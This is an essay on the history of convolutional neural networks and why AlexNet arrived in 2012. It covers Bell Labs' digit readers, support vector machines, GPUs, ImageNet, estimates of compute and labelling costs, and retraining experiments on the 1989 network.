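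In 1989 it was also far from obvious that networks benefited from structure borrowed from the visual cortex. Martin and Pittman, at the research consortium MCC in Austin, trained networks by backpropagation on digits from bank cheques and on hand-printed letters. With a large training set, the networks typically misread 4–5% of characters, or 1–2% if they could reject the hardest tenth. They found that the layout and size of the network had "surprisingly little effect" on how it handled new examples. Le Cun and colleagues at Bell Labs reported that layout matters a great deal, but their network misread 3.4% of a test set that mixed handwritten and printed digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, of which it misread about 4.6%. Its error rate fell to 1% when it rejected 9% of digits. The comparison is loose, because the two groups used different digits and about half of the Bell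 Labs errors came from digits that an earlier program had separated badly. Still, a reader comparing the two papers in 1990 would have seen no clear gain from imitating the visual cortex.

By 1993, according to Schmidhuber, other groups had nonetheless applied convolutional networks to isolated spoken words, three-dimensional objects in pictures and biometric images. *Optical implementation of a shift-invariant neocognitron* (1993) describes a version that computed with light and holograms. In total, at least seven groups had worked on these networks within 14 years of Fukushima's first publication.

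AT&T also patented its version, applying in November 1989 and receiving the patent two years later, according to AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing*. The patent did not stop Microsoft researchers from publishing convolutional networks for reading documents in 2003 and 2006, before it expired.

### From zip codes to cheques

The Bell Labs work advanced quickly while the task was small. In 1988 the group still chose the connections of the first few layers by hand, and a year later the network learned all of them. The network in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) had 9,760 separately adjustable weights and misread 5.0% of its test digits, according to KubeDojo's *The Convolutional Breakthrough*, a chapter of an online history of AI. Its successor did slightly better with 2,578 weights,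 after the group had pruned the rest.

Computing speed already limited progress. Le Cun and colleagues needed about three days on a Sun workstation for 30 passes through 9,840 digits, or little more than one tiny image a second. Even so, training scaled up far better than they had expected from results on small artificial problems, and after first trials on letters they judged that the method would extend directly to larger tasks.

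One larger task was reading cheques. According to the 2010 survey, AT&T's convolutional cheque reader went into cash machines in Europe and the United States in 1993 and into large bank machines in 1996. That first commercial use came 13 years after the neocognitron and four years after the 1989 networks. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the mature network, LeNet-5, but gives inconsistent figures for its use: several million cheques a day in the summary and millions a month in the introduction. According to KubeDojo, the paper also explains that nobody considered a network as complex as LeNet-5 in 1989 because the workstations of the day could not have handled it.

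Bell Labs also built special hardware. Its ANNA chip of the early 1990s could do up to 4 billion multiply-and-add steps a second, about 300 times as many as the signal processor that ran the 1989 network. But it stored each weight in only 6 bits, which is enough to run a trained network but probably too coarse to train one.

### Why vision researchers went another way

During the 1990s and 2000s, most machine learning researchers turned to support vector machines. A support vector machine takes a fixed list of measurements of each example and finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, whereas a neural network might in principle settle on a poor one. Understanding AI describes an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 in which both the lecture and the textbook gave the impression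 that neural networks had become a backwater.

Support vector machines gained this position even though convolutional networks beat all the other methods when LeCun and colleagues compared them on a standard set of handwritten digits in 1998. Neural networks did less well on photographs. According to Understanding AI, LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images, but it "didn't go well", and some of the researchers then moved to other projects.

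Vision researchers designed image measurements by hand and passed them to a support vector machine. In slides for an April 2010 talk, LeCun (2010) gave the example of a method that Dalal and Triggs had published in 2005. It finds the edges in a picture, counts how many lie at each angle in each small region, and passes the counts to the support vector machine. LeCun titled the slide "Modern" object recognition, putting the first word in quotation marks.

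That method resembles Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex more closely than its users' low opinion of neural networks would suggest. It detects edges at each orientation and then pools over a neighbourhood, which is roughly what simple and complex cells do, and LeCun and colleagues draw much the same parallel in the 2010 survey. But mainstream methods did not learn their filters, and they did not repeat these steps over several stages as the cortex does. At a panel in 2008, LeCun told vision researchers that their models were "shallow" and that the mammalian visual cortex is deeper. The argument seems to have changed few minds at the time, though Hassabis and his co-authors later recommended using neuroscience in this way, as evidence for an idea that AI already has.

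The benchmarks of the time help to explain why. One of the most popular was Caltech 101, a set of about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories that Fei-Fei Li had collected before ImageNet. With 30 training pictures per category, the best network in the 2010 survey classified 65.5% of the test pictures correctly, about as many as a popular method that combined hand-designed features with a support vector machine. A version of the network with random filters, in which only the final classifier was trained, still got 62.9%. Learning the filters was the main advantage of convolutional networks, but it added less than three percentage points, so researchers who judged by Caltech 101 had little reason to switch.

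Another result in the survey supports the other side. The network reached those scores only with a rectifying activation function and a step that evened out local contrast, which its builders took from models of vision in the brain. With the traditional activation function and plain averaging, the same network got about 30%, even after full training. Anyone who had tried an ordinary convolutional network on Caltech 101 a few years earlier would have concluded that the design did not work on photographs, when the problem was two missing operations that needed too little computation to require a better computer. This is the clearest sign in the documents that a missing piece of the training recipe discredited the whole design.

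Companies kept using convolutional networks for narrower jobs. By 2010, according to the survey, Microsoft was using them to read Arabic and Chinese characters, and Google used one to find faces and licence plates in Street View to protect people's privacy. NEC used them to track supermarket customers and estimate their sex and age, and France Télécom used them to detect faces for video conferences. Each of these jobs involves a handful of categories, for which a company can collect thousands of labelled examples. Nobody had such a collection for objects in general. Convolutional networks were therefore in steady commercial use throughout the years when they are supposed to have been forgotten, but in areas that academic vision researchers were not following.

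### Graphics chips and DanNet

A few people ran neural networks on GPUs before Nvidia made it easy. Schmidhuber's history lists Oh and Jung, who in 2004 sped up an ordinary network by a factor of 20. In 2006 Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, at Microsoft, got only a factor of four with a shallow convolutional network for reading documents. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford reported a factor of up to 70 for deep networks that learned from unlabelled data. The DanNet group reached 60 with deep convolutional networks in 2011. Each team measured against its own baseline, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gain for convolutional networks clearly went from modest to very large within five years. Both the chips and the programmers' skills improved over that time. Research groups could afford GPUs some years before most of them knew how to use them well. Schmidhuber writes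 that DanNet required a precise understanding of the inner workings of GPUs, which convenient software has since hidden from users.

People were slow to learn CUDA, in AI and elsewhere. When Nvidia announced it in late 2006, investors were dismayed at the expense, and by the end of 2008 the company's share price had fallen by 70%, according to a New Yorker article quoted by Understanding AI. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a speech-recognition network with CUDA, and Hinton presented the results at a conference. He then wrote to Nvidia that he had just told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one. The company refused. So by the end of 2009 a large part of the field had heard this advice from a well-known researcher, and anyone who took it could have been using Nvidia's cards almost three years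 before AlexNet.

From 2006, many of the believers also wrongly thought that a deep network could learn only after unsupervised pre-training, a preliminary phase in which the layers learn from unlabelled examples. Schmidhuber recalls the claim that "nobody in their right mind would ever suggest" training deep networks with plain backpropagation. In 2010 his postdoc Dan Cireșan and colleagues did so on GPUs and set a record on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. A reviewer called the paper a wake-up call. In the Caltech 101 results from the same year, pre-training raised the network's score only from 64.7% to 65.5% once it had the better activation function. Cireșan's group could correct the error because a GPU made the decisive experiment quick, which supports Gwern's account of how cheap computing helps researchers find methods that work. The better activation function, however,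 depended on somebody trying it rather than on a faster chip.

After winning two contests in 2011, DanNet, named after Cireșan, won two more in 2012, by Schmidhuber's count, one in image segmentation and one in detecting cancer in medical images. In the 2011 traffic sign contest, its error rate was 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the closest rival program, a convolutional network from LeCun's team. Unlike AlexNet, DanNet used neither rectified linear units nor dropout. Schmidhuber concludes that neither is really necessary for winning vision contests, and that the only really important task at the time was making known methods run much faster on GPUs. DanNet's victories are good evidence for this on signs and characters, but they don't show that the same network would have won on ImageNet, which it did not enter and which has far more categories and messier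 pictures.

### Fourteen million labelled pictures

Li's plan for ImageNet started from an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that the average person recognizes about 30,000 kinds of object. Her earlier dataset, Caltech 101, covered only 101. At Princeton, from 2007, she went through WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, removed the verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns, and kept 22,000 countable things, such as ambulances and zucchini. Her team found candidate pictures with Google's image search and then needed people to check them. Li had checked the pictures for Caltech 101 herself over a few months.

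ImageNet required three people to look at each of the 14 million pictures in the final set, about 42 million judgements in all. That was far too much for hired students, but on Mechanical Turk the team could recruit as many people as it needed and pay them only for the work they did. Li writes that her laboratory still spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

Amazon had opened Mechanical Turk only a couple of years before Li discovered it, and the supply of pictures was also new because it came from photographs people had put on the web. Li therefore began close to the earliest date at which an ordinary university group could have built such a collection. For the data, the slow spread of ideas could explain perhaps two years of delay at most.

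Li submitted ImageNet to the main computer vision conference of 2009, and the organizers gave it a poster rather than a talk. Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010, and a support vector machine won with results only slightly better than existing work. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and another support vector machine won, barely improving on the first. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. DanNet's fast program existed by February 2011, so for a year and a half different groups had a suitable dataset and a suitable program, but nobody combined them.

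### What the participants blamed

Most people who took part in these events attribute the delay to a lack of resources. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in their AlexNet paper that they expected better results simply from waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Hinton later listed four faults, two of which concern method rather than resources. Schmidhuber disagrees with Hinton about who deserves credit but puts the same weight on GPUs. Karpathy, who had no part in AlexNet, would give the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks bigger and who built Google's image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. He describes Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton as having done the final assembly, and he finds it hard to name any single change that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years.

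This testimony has limited value because it all comes from people who were right or who admire those who were. People who bet on the same method and gave up in 1995 are less likely to write histories. The witnesses also discuss who deserves credit, when the useful question is about timing, and none of them identifies which ingredient arrived last. Karpathy comes closest with his doubt about single changes.

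Statements made before 2012 are less affected by hindsight, because there was not yet a boom to explain. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues explained why recognition systems had come to rely more on learning and less on hand-designed features. They named cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases, and learning methods that could handle large amounts of data, and called the last of these "very important". Their list is balanced across computing power, data and ideas.

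In a 2010 survey, LeCun, the leading expert on convolutional networks, and his colleagues noted that training these networks takes many labelled examples, but they treated this as a burden to reduce. Much of the paper concerns ways of managing with fewer, and they expected that a major challenge of the next decade would be learning good features from labelled and unlabelled data together. ImageNet had been out for a year. Hinton and Bengio had also spent years trying to reduce the need for labelled data. This may have been a sensible response to scarcity, but it also means that even the people who believed most firmly in neural networks did not foresee in 2010 that a large labelled collection and plain backpropagation would be enough. In hindsight they remember having been short of data and computers, but at the time they were also unsure how to use them.

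### Did the field neglect neural networks?

The rival, social explanation is that reviewers, funders and students avoided neural networks because they were out of fashion, and that the method would have succeeded earlier if the field had given it a fair hearing. The best testimony comes from Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher who counts himself among the sceptics of the time. In a 2017 foreword to the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM, he recalls an inside joke that putting "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The joke is weaker evidence than rejection rates would be, but it suggests that reviewers did not welcome such papers. Malik also writes that, before 2012, most computer vision researchers did not think neural networks could compete with hand-designed features and architectures.

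Malik was also at the workshop in Florence in October 2012 where Krizhevsky presented AlexNet. According to Understanding AI, LeCun stood up and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision. Malik remembers that everyone was impressed, but that people argued about whether the result would extend from labeling whole images to finding the objects in them, and whether other groups could reproduce it. They also asked what guaranteed that training would find good weights, since it can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist.

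Practitioners already had an answer to that last worry. LeCun and colleagues had written in 1998 that, despite early warnings, local minima did not seem to be a major problem in practice, perhaps because oversized networks have extra directions in which to escape them. In lecture slides from July 2010, LeCun (2010) joked that training large networks would be "horrible! (not really, actually)". Yet in 2012 some leading vision researchers were still raising local minima as an open question. The practical finding took 14 years to spread between two neighbouring fields whose researchers used the same benchmarks and often attended the same conferences.

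The sceptics also had respectable reasons. Existing theory suggested that large networks should not generalize. Sejnowski (2020) writes in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* that, by the statistics of how many examples a model needs, the successes of deep learning "should not be possible". Neural-network researchers shared some of this caution, and most used a single hidden layer because they had found networks with more than two or three hard to train. On the images that vision researchers cared about, neural networks did no better than hand-designed features. Malik attributes this to the datasets, saying that Caltech 101 and its successor PASCAL VOC had too few training images, while vision researchers regarded the digit datasets as toys.

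Vision researchers also changed their minds quickly. Malik had once told Hinton that only results on the real-world datasets they used would convince them, and he likes to think that this conversation helped to inspire AlexNet. After AlexNet's results were presented in Florence, sceptics and believers alike tested them. Within a year or two, a group had used ideas from computer vision to adapt the network to find objects within pictures, and a neural network now had the best results on PASCAL VOC. Either side could take this as vindication. The field gave up its main method within two years of one strong result, so it had not been resisting from prejudice alone. But Malik's standard also meant that neural networks would look bad until somebody had built a collection on the scale of ImageNet, and few people who thought so poorly of them had a motive to build one for their sake. Malik has an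 interest here too, because a former sceptic who gives "a lot of credit" to big data and big computation is also explaining why it was reasonable to doubt.

The researchers who never gave up on neural networks are a better test of the neglect explanation than anyone's recollections. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Schmidhuber believed in them throughout, and Microsoft and AT&T had money and working products. Before 2012, none of them could recognize objects in ordinary photographs at anything like AlexNet's level, so belief alone was not enough. But few other researchers were working on neural networks. A few took up Fukushima's design within a decade or so, mostly for speech and handwriting, and most vision researchers never tried it. With more people at work, somebody would probably have noticed sooner that the traditional activation function was severely limiting the networks, that deep networks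 did not need pre-training, and that GPUs could do far better than Microsoft's factor of four.

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk around 2005, and Li's team needed two years of crowdsourced labelling. Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006. If researchers had believed in large networks all along, they might therefore have had something like AlexNet as early as about 2008, four years before it appeared, provided that the chips of that year were fast enough and somebody had worked out the recipe. To get it sooner, a sponsor would have had to buy the labels and the computing at 1990s prices.

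## Calculations of when the computing power and data became affordable

Most people involved in AlexNet remember being short of computing power and data. We can check those memories with arithmetic, because the network's design determines how much computation its training needed, and the speeds and prices of many old computers are on record.

### AlexNet's training run

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A network's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Nearly all of the work consists of multiply-adds, in which the computer multiplies an input by a connection strength and adds the result to a running total. GPU makers usually count a multiply-add as two FLOP, as does *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

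AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiply-adds to process one image. A training step costs about three times as much as merely recognizing an image, because it also includes backpropagation. The training set had 1.2 million images, and the program went through it 90 times:

0.7 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, using a slightly higher count per image. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, also at OpenAI, retrained the network for *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their total is 2.7 × 10¹⁷ because they counted a multiply-add as one operation. Counting it as two gives 5.3 × 10¹⁷.

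The training time gives a second estimate. Krizhevsky used two GTX 580 graphics cards for five to six days. Each card could do at most 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, so together they could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in five and a half days. OpenAI assumes that GPUs reach about a third of their maximum speed when training networks, which gives 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That fraction is a rule of thumb, so the close agreement with the count is partly luck. But training can't have used more than about three times the count, because the cards could not have run that fast.

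### From a workstation to a supercomputer

The 1989 zip code network needed about 64,000 multiply-adds per image, and LeCun's group showed it 7,291 images 23 times. By the same method, its training took about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Training ran for three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which therefore averaged about 0.25 million FLOP per second. This estimate may be too low by about a factor of two, since the group's next network processed 1.8 times as many images in about the same time.

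At 0.25 million FLOP per second, training AlexNet would take about 57,000 years. AlexNet used roughly seven million times as much compute as the 1989 network, because each image took 11,000 times as much compute to process and training processed about 640 times as many images. The Bell Labs group also had faster chips. The signal processor on which they ran the finished network would have needed about 570 years, judging by its stated speed. Their ANNA chip would have needed 21 months at full speed, but it stored weights with too little precision for training.

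Supercomputers were much faster. Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* lists the record holders of the 1990s on Linpack, a test that measures how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations. The last column shows AlexNet's training compute divided by each record speed.

| Year | Record holder | Billion FLOP per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
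| 1990 | Intel iPSC/860 | 2.6 | 5.5 years |
| 1991 | Intel Delta | 13.9 | 1 year |
| 1992 | Thinking Machines CM-5 | 59.7 | 87 days |
| 1993 | Intel Paragon | 143 | 36 days |
| 1994 | Intel Paragon, more processors | 281 | 19 days |
| 1996 | Intel ASCI Red | 1,060 | 5 days |

In the 1980s, no amount of money would have bought a computer that could train AlexNet in a practical time. NEC's SX-2 of 1983, one of the fastest computers of its day, would have needed 11 years even at its maximum speed. By 1993 a national laboratory could in principle have trained the network in about a month. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, would have needed about as long as Krizhevsky's two graphics cards took. It had more than 9,000 Pentium Pro processors and, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, was the world's fastest computer for those three years.

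Five days is a best case, because Linpack suits such machines unusually well. OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors reach only 17% of their maximum speed on neural networks. ASCI Red's maximum was 1.8 trillion FLOP per second, so at 17% of that speed, the run would take 17 days.

Splitting the work across the machine would also have been hard. ASCI Red had 4,536 compute nodes, each with two processors and 128 megabytes of memory. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes, so no node could have held the whole network. Krizhevsky's program also updated the weights after every 128 images, about 840,000 times in total. In a five-day run, thousands of nodes would have had half a second per update to calculate their shares and exchange results. OpenAI notes that even in 2014 to 2016, when large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, spreading training over more chips brought diminishing returns.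 A team in 1997 would have had to work out much of how to split the training for itself, so its first run might have taken months.

Money was a bigger obstacle. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* gives the contract price of ASCI Red as $55 million, while Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported $46 million. Spread over the three years when ASCI Red was the fastest computer, $55 million comes to about $50,000 a day, before electricity and staff. A five-day run would have cost roughly $250,000, and a 17-day run $850,000. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards cost about $1,000 together, and he could use them all year.

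Hsu (2025) recounts in the Computer History Museum article *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. If every run had taken five and a half days, he could have completed at most 66 in a year, though he could stop bad ones early. On ASCI Red, 66 runs would have cost about $16.5 million, and 200 would have occupied the whole machine for nearly three years.

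ASCI Red existed by 1997, but a research group could not have paid for the trial runs, the expense that Gwern's argument depends on. The US government paid for ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons without test explosions. Funding such a computer when budgets were tight took "a compelling argument", according to Mattson and Henry, and nobody had a comparable one for neural networks.

However, the cost of trial runs depends on how many have to be full size. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky had already written a program for training convolutional networks on GPUs and used it on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, before he turned to ImageNet. A team in 1997 could have prepared in the same way on cheaper computers and saved the supercomputer for a handful of large runs. Five such runs would have cost about $1.25 million, which was a great deal for a computer vision project, but a large company or a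 defence agency could have afforded it.

### When ordinary groups could afford it

Training AlexNet within a week takes about 750 billion FLOP per second. In August 2003, KASY0, a cluster of ordinary PCs at the University of Kentucky, ran Linpack at 471 billion FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for neural networks. At that speed, training AlexNet would take 11 days. The cluster cost less than $39,500, which a single research grant could cover.

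AlexNet would have been a poor fit for a cluster like this. Sending 240 megabytes over a 100-megabit office network takes about 19 seconds, so doing it for each of 840,000 updates would take half a year. A group in 2003 would have needed a network with far fewer weights, or a way to update them less often. Both were physically possible, but the group would have had to solve a research problem before starting on the main one.

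GPUs avoided most of this trouble because one or two cards could do all the training. In June 2008 AMD released the first cards that could exceed a trillion FLOP per second. At a third of that speed, two of them would have trained AlexNet in about eight days, so the chips of 2008 were fast enough, at least for people who could program them well. Memory was the tighter constraint. Krizhevsky's cards had three gigabytes each, which limited the size of his network, and most consumer cards in 2008 had one gigabyte or less. A 2008 version of AlexNet would have had to be smaller or use more cards.

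By this calculation, compute became affordable sometime between 2003, for a group willing to redesign the network around a cluster, and 2008, for a group that learned to program GPUs. ImageNet came out in 2009, so compute was probably not the last requirement to be met, but it became affordable late enough to account for most of the 32 years since the neocognitron.

Researchers could have afforded more computing power than they used. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. The earlier rate is uncertain because it is based on only 19 systems, and the data are consistent with a doubling time of 17 to 29 months. OpenAI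 similarly estimated that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, but its figures for individual systems could be off by up to a factor of ten.

The computing used to train AI systems grew slowly before 2010 because of both the price of computing and how much researchers were willing to spend on it. OpenAI points out that booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on this growth, which weakens the view that neural networks languished because they were unfashionable. Researchers seem to have spent a fairly constant amount on computing, so they could use more only as it became cheaper. But chips did not suddenly start to improve three times as fast in 2010. OpenAI attributes the later growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Researchers could have been willing to spend somewhat more before then.

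AlexNet is an extreme case. On Sevilla and colleagues' trend line, a typical system in 2010 was trained with about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Two years later, AlexNet used over 2,000 times as much, on $1,000 worth of graphics cards. At the old rate of growth, that increase would have taken more than 18 years. Researchers had therefore left a lot of cheap computing power unused, sometimes because their datasets were too small to need it. Someone training a network on 60,000 handwritten digits, for example, has little use for 10¹⁷ FLOP.

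### Pixels and labels

The 1989 training set had 7,291 images of 16 by 16 grey pixels, or about 1.9 million numbers. AlexNet's had 1.2 million images, which Krizhevsky scaled to 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or about 236 billion numbers. AlexNet's training set therefore had roughly 125,000 times as much data but only 165 times as many labels, which people have to supply.

A rich laboratory could have stored the pictures without serious difficulty. Uncompressed, at one byte per number, they take up 236 gigabytes. ASCI Red had 594 gigabytes of memory and two disk systems of a terabyte each, so it could have held the whole set in memory. As ordinary compressed files, the pictures took up 27 gigabytes.

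The digits had been much easier to collect, because people routinely write zip codes on envelopes and each digit belongs to one of only ten categories. Le Cun and colleagues added 3,349 printed digits in 35 fonts. They noted that both the training and test sets contained many ambiguous examples and even some with the wrong label. The network still learned, so someone building a larger set could have tolerated some labelling errors.

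No source gives a price for labelling a million photographs in the 1990s, but it can be roughly estimated. If three people check each picture, as they did for ImageNet, and each look takes five seconds, 1.2 million pictures take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years for one full-time worker. At $10 an hour, that costs $50,000. If only one candidate picture in ten were good enough, checking the rejects as well would raise the cost to about $500,000. On the same assumptions, the 14 million pictures in the full ImageNet would take 29 years, not counting rejects. This is the same order of magnitude as the 18 years or more that hired students would have needed.

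Labels for the contest's pictures would thus have cost about as much as one or two runs on ASCI Red. Without the web, the pictures themselves would probably have cost more. A team needed about 1,200 varied photographs of each of 1,000 kinds of object, and in the early 1990s most photographs were on paper or film. Even at a dollar each to find, license and scan, the pictures in the final set would have cost $1.2 million, and the cost of rejected pictures could have raised the total several times over. A sponsor who could afford ASCI Red could also have afforded this, but a university group could not have.

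After Google opened its image search in 2001, pictures were nearly free to collect. A group with half a million dollars could then have hired people to label them, several years before Amazon opened Mechanical Turk. The web of 2001 may not have had enough good pictures in every category, but a set half the size of ImageNet would still have been far larger than any other. Crowdsourcing made labels cheaper and much easier to organize, but it was not strictly necessary. A well-funded group could have had the data ready by about 2003, six years before ImageNet. But such a group had no reason to spend that much on labels, because most vision researchers did not expect so many examples to help.

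### What better methods are worth in years

All of these calculations assume AlexNet's design. A better design might have reached the same accuracy with less compute, and therefore on an older computer.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which was 79.1% with five guesses per picture in their own rerun. They trained each network, mostly using publicly available code with the recommended settings, and counted the FLOP it needed to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 (2018) needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet-b0 (2019) needed 44 times less. EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet after four passes through the pictures instead of 90, and each pass took half as much compute.

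A 44-fold reduction in computing is about five and a half doublings. At one doubling every 20 months, the pace before 2010, that equals about nine years of progress in computing. With the methods of 2019, a group in 2003 could have matched AlexNet for about as much money as Krizhevsky spent in 2012. With the same methods, the record-holding supercomputer of 1990 in the table would have needed 46 days instead of five and a half years, but LeCun's workstation would still have needed about 1,300 years.

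The 44-fold figure does not show that more insight alone could have brought AlexNet forward by nine years, because it includes methods that people found after 2012 with the help of much faster computers. Part of EfficientNet's advantage came from architecture search, in which a program designs and tests many networks. OpenAI estimates that one early search trained 12,800 networks and used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 4,000 times as much as AlexNet. ASCI Red would have needed almost 60 years to run it. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run of each network, so the 44-fold figure leaves out the computation used to find the design. Without EfficientNet, the saving is 25-fold, or a little under eight years.

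AlexNet's success also attracted much of the money for later research. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. The few neural-network researchers of the 1990s could hardly have matched what a field with that much money did in seven years.

The measurement is somewhat imprecise. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if Krizhevsky had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, gradually in the newer networks they trained, but kept the original schedule of sudden drops for AlexNet. The gradual schedule often made a network two to four times as efficient on their measure, so a minor detail of training can improve efficiency as much as a few years of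 hardware progress.

Hernandez and Brown think that 44 is probably too low as a measure of all progress in algorithms. The designers of the later networks had tuned them for their own best accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. More importantly, the figure leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible, because nobody had reached that accuracy before and there is no earlier run to compare it with. An older method might have needed a hundred times as much compute or more. Since researchers lacked the ideas behind AlexNet before 2012, the 44-fold figure is better read as an example of how far ideas can replace compute than as an estimate of how many years were lost.

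Newer estimates are higher but very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image-recognition systems. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the central estimate is that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, but anything from four to 25 months fits the data. The table applies these rates to the seven years from 2012 to 2019 and converts each saving in compute into time at 20 months per doubling.

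| Estimate | Compute saved by 2019 | Equivalent in hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 44-fold | 9 years |
| Same, if AlexNet had stopped at 62 passes | 30-fold | 8 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, slowest rate | 10-fold | 6 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, central rate | 650-fold | 16 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, fastest rate | 2 million-fold | 35 years |

The fastest rate is hard to believe over so long a period. Epoch AI warns that the model may not be valid for some of its predictions. Even without the fastest rate, the table's estimates range from about six to 16 years, so the conversion gives only a rough estimate of how much hardware progress an idea replaces. More recent work on other kinds of model has not narrowed that range for images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests and found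 faster efficiency gains than earlier studies had, though the results were broadly consistent.

Many improvements also work only at a large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithms for language models became about 2.1 times as efficient each year, but attributes 88% of the gain, measured in doublings, to changes whose benefit grows with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough compute. This objection is weaker for the 44-fold result, because EfficientNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with only about 10¹⁶ FLOP. But that is still about 160,000 times what the 1989 network used, and the saving may shrink or vanish on a workstation of that time.

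Better algorithms also reduced the need for labelled pictures less than the need for computing power. EfficientNet went through the training set fewer times, but it still used the same set of more than a million pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu find that improvements in image recognition have mostly saved computing power, not data. With EfficientNet's design, the $39,500 cluster of 2003 would have needed about six hours for training at its Linpack speed, plus the time lost to its slow connections. But its owners would have had no ImageNet, and making one would have cost perhaps ten times as much as the cluster.

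## Experiments that retrain old networks with new methods

Computer speeds and prices show what a research group could have afforded, but researchers have to retrain an old network to find out how well it would have performed with better methods. Karpathy did this in 2022 with the digit reader that LeCun's group had built in 1989.

### The 1989 digit reader with the methods of 2022

Karpathy rebuilt the network from the published description and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, compared with three days on the Bell Labs workstation. The original digits seem to have disappeared, so he took the same number from MNIST, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. He had to guess some details, such as how the first two layers connect, and he used a simpler optimizer than the original. His copy misread 4.09% of the test digits and *LeCun 1989 CNN*, a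 separate reconstruction, misread 4.19%, compared with 5.0% for the original. Both copies may have done better because MNIST's digits are slightly easier.

Karpathy then added later methods one at a time, keeping each one. He also trained the network with the 1989 methods on about seven times as many digits, and finally combined the extra digits with the new methods.

| Version | Passes through the training set | Errors in 2,007 digits | Error rate |
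|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| + cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW optimizer | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| + shifted images | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 digits | 100 | 54 | 2.74% |
| New methods, 50,000 digits | not given | 24 | 1.25% |

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. In 1989 it was the squared distance between the ten outputs and their targets, +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Cross-entropy instead treats the outputs as probabilities and penalizes the network for giving the right digit a low probability. With this loss, the network classified every training digit correctly but did slightly worse on the test digits, so it was memorizing its examples. AdamW, an optimizer from the late 2010s, sets a separate step size for each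 weight and also pulls the weights towards zero, which discourages memorizing. Karpathy then shifted the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice. Finally, he added dropout and replaced the network's tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and +1, with rectified linear units.

With 82 errors in 2,007 digits, chance alone could easily move the count by nine in either direction, so the effects of the new loss and the new optimizer are too small to interpret. The fall from 82 to 32 is far too large to be chance, but Karpathy watched the test error as he chose the changes, so the final count is probably a little too low.

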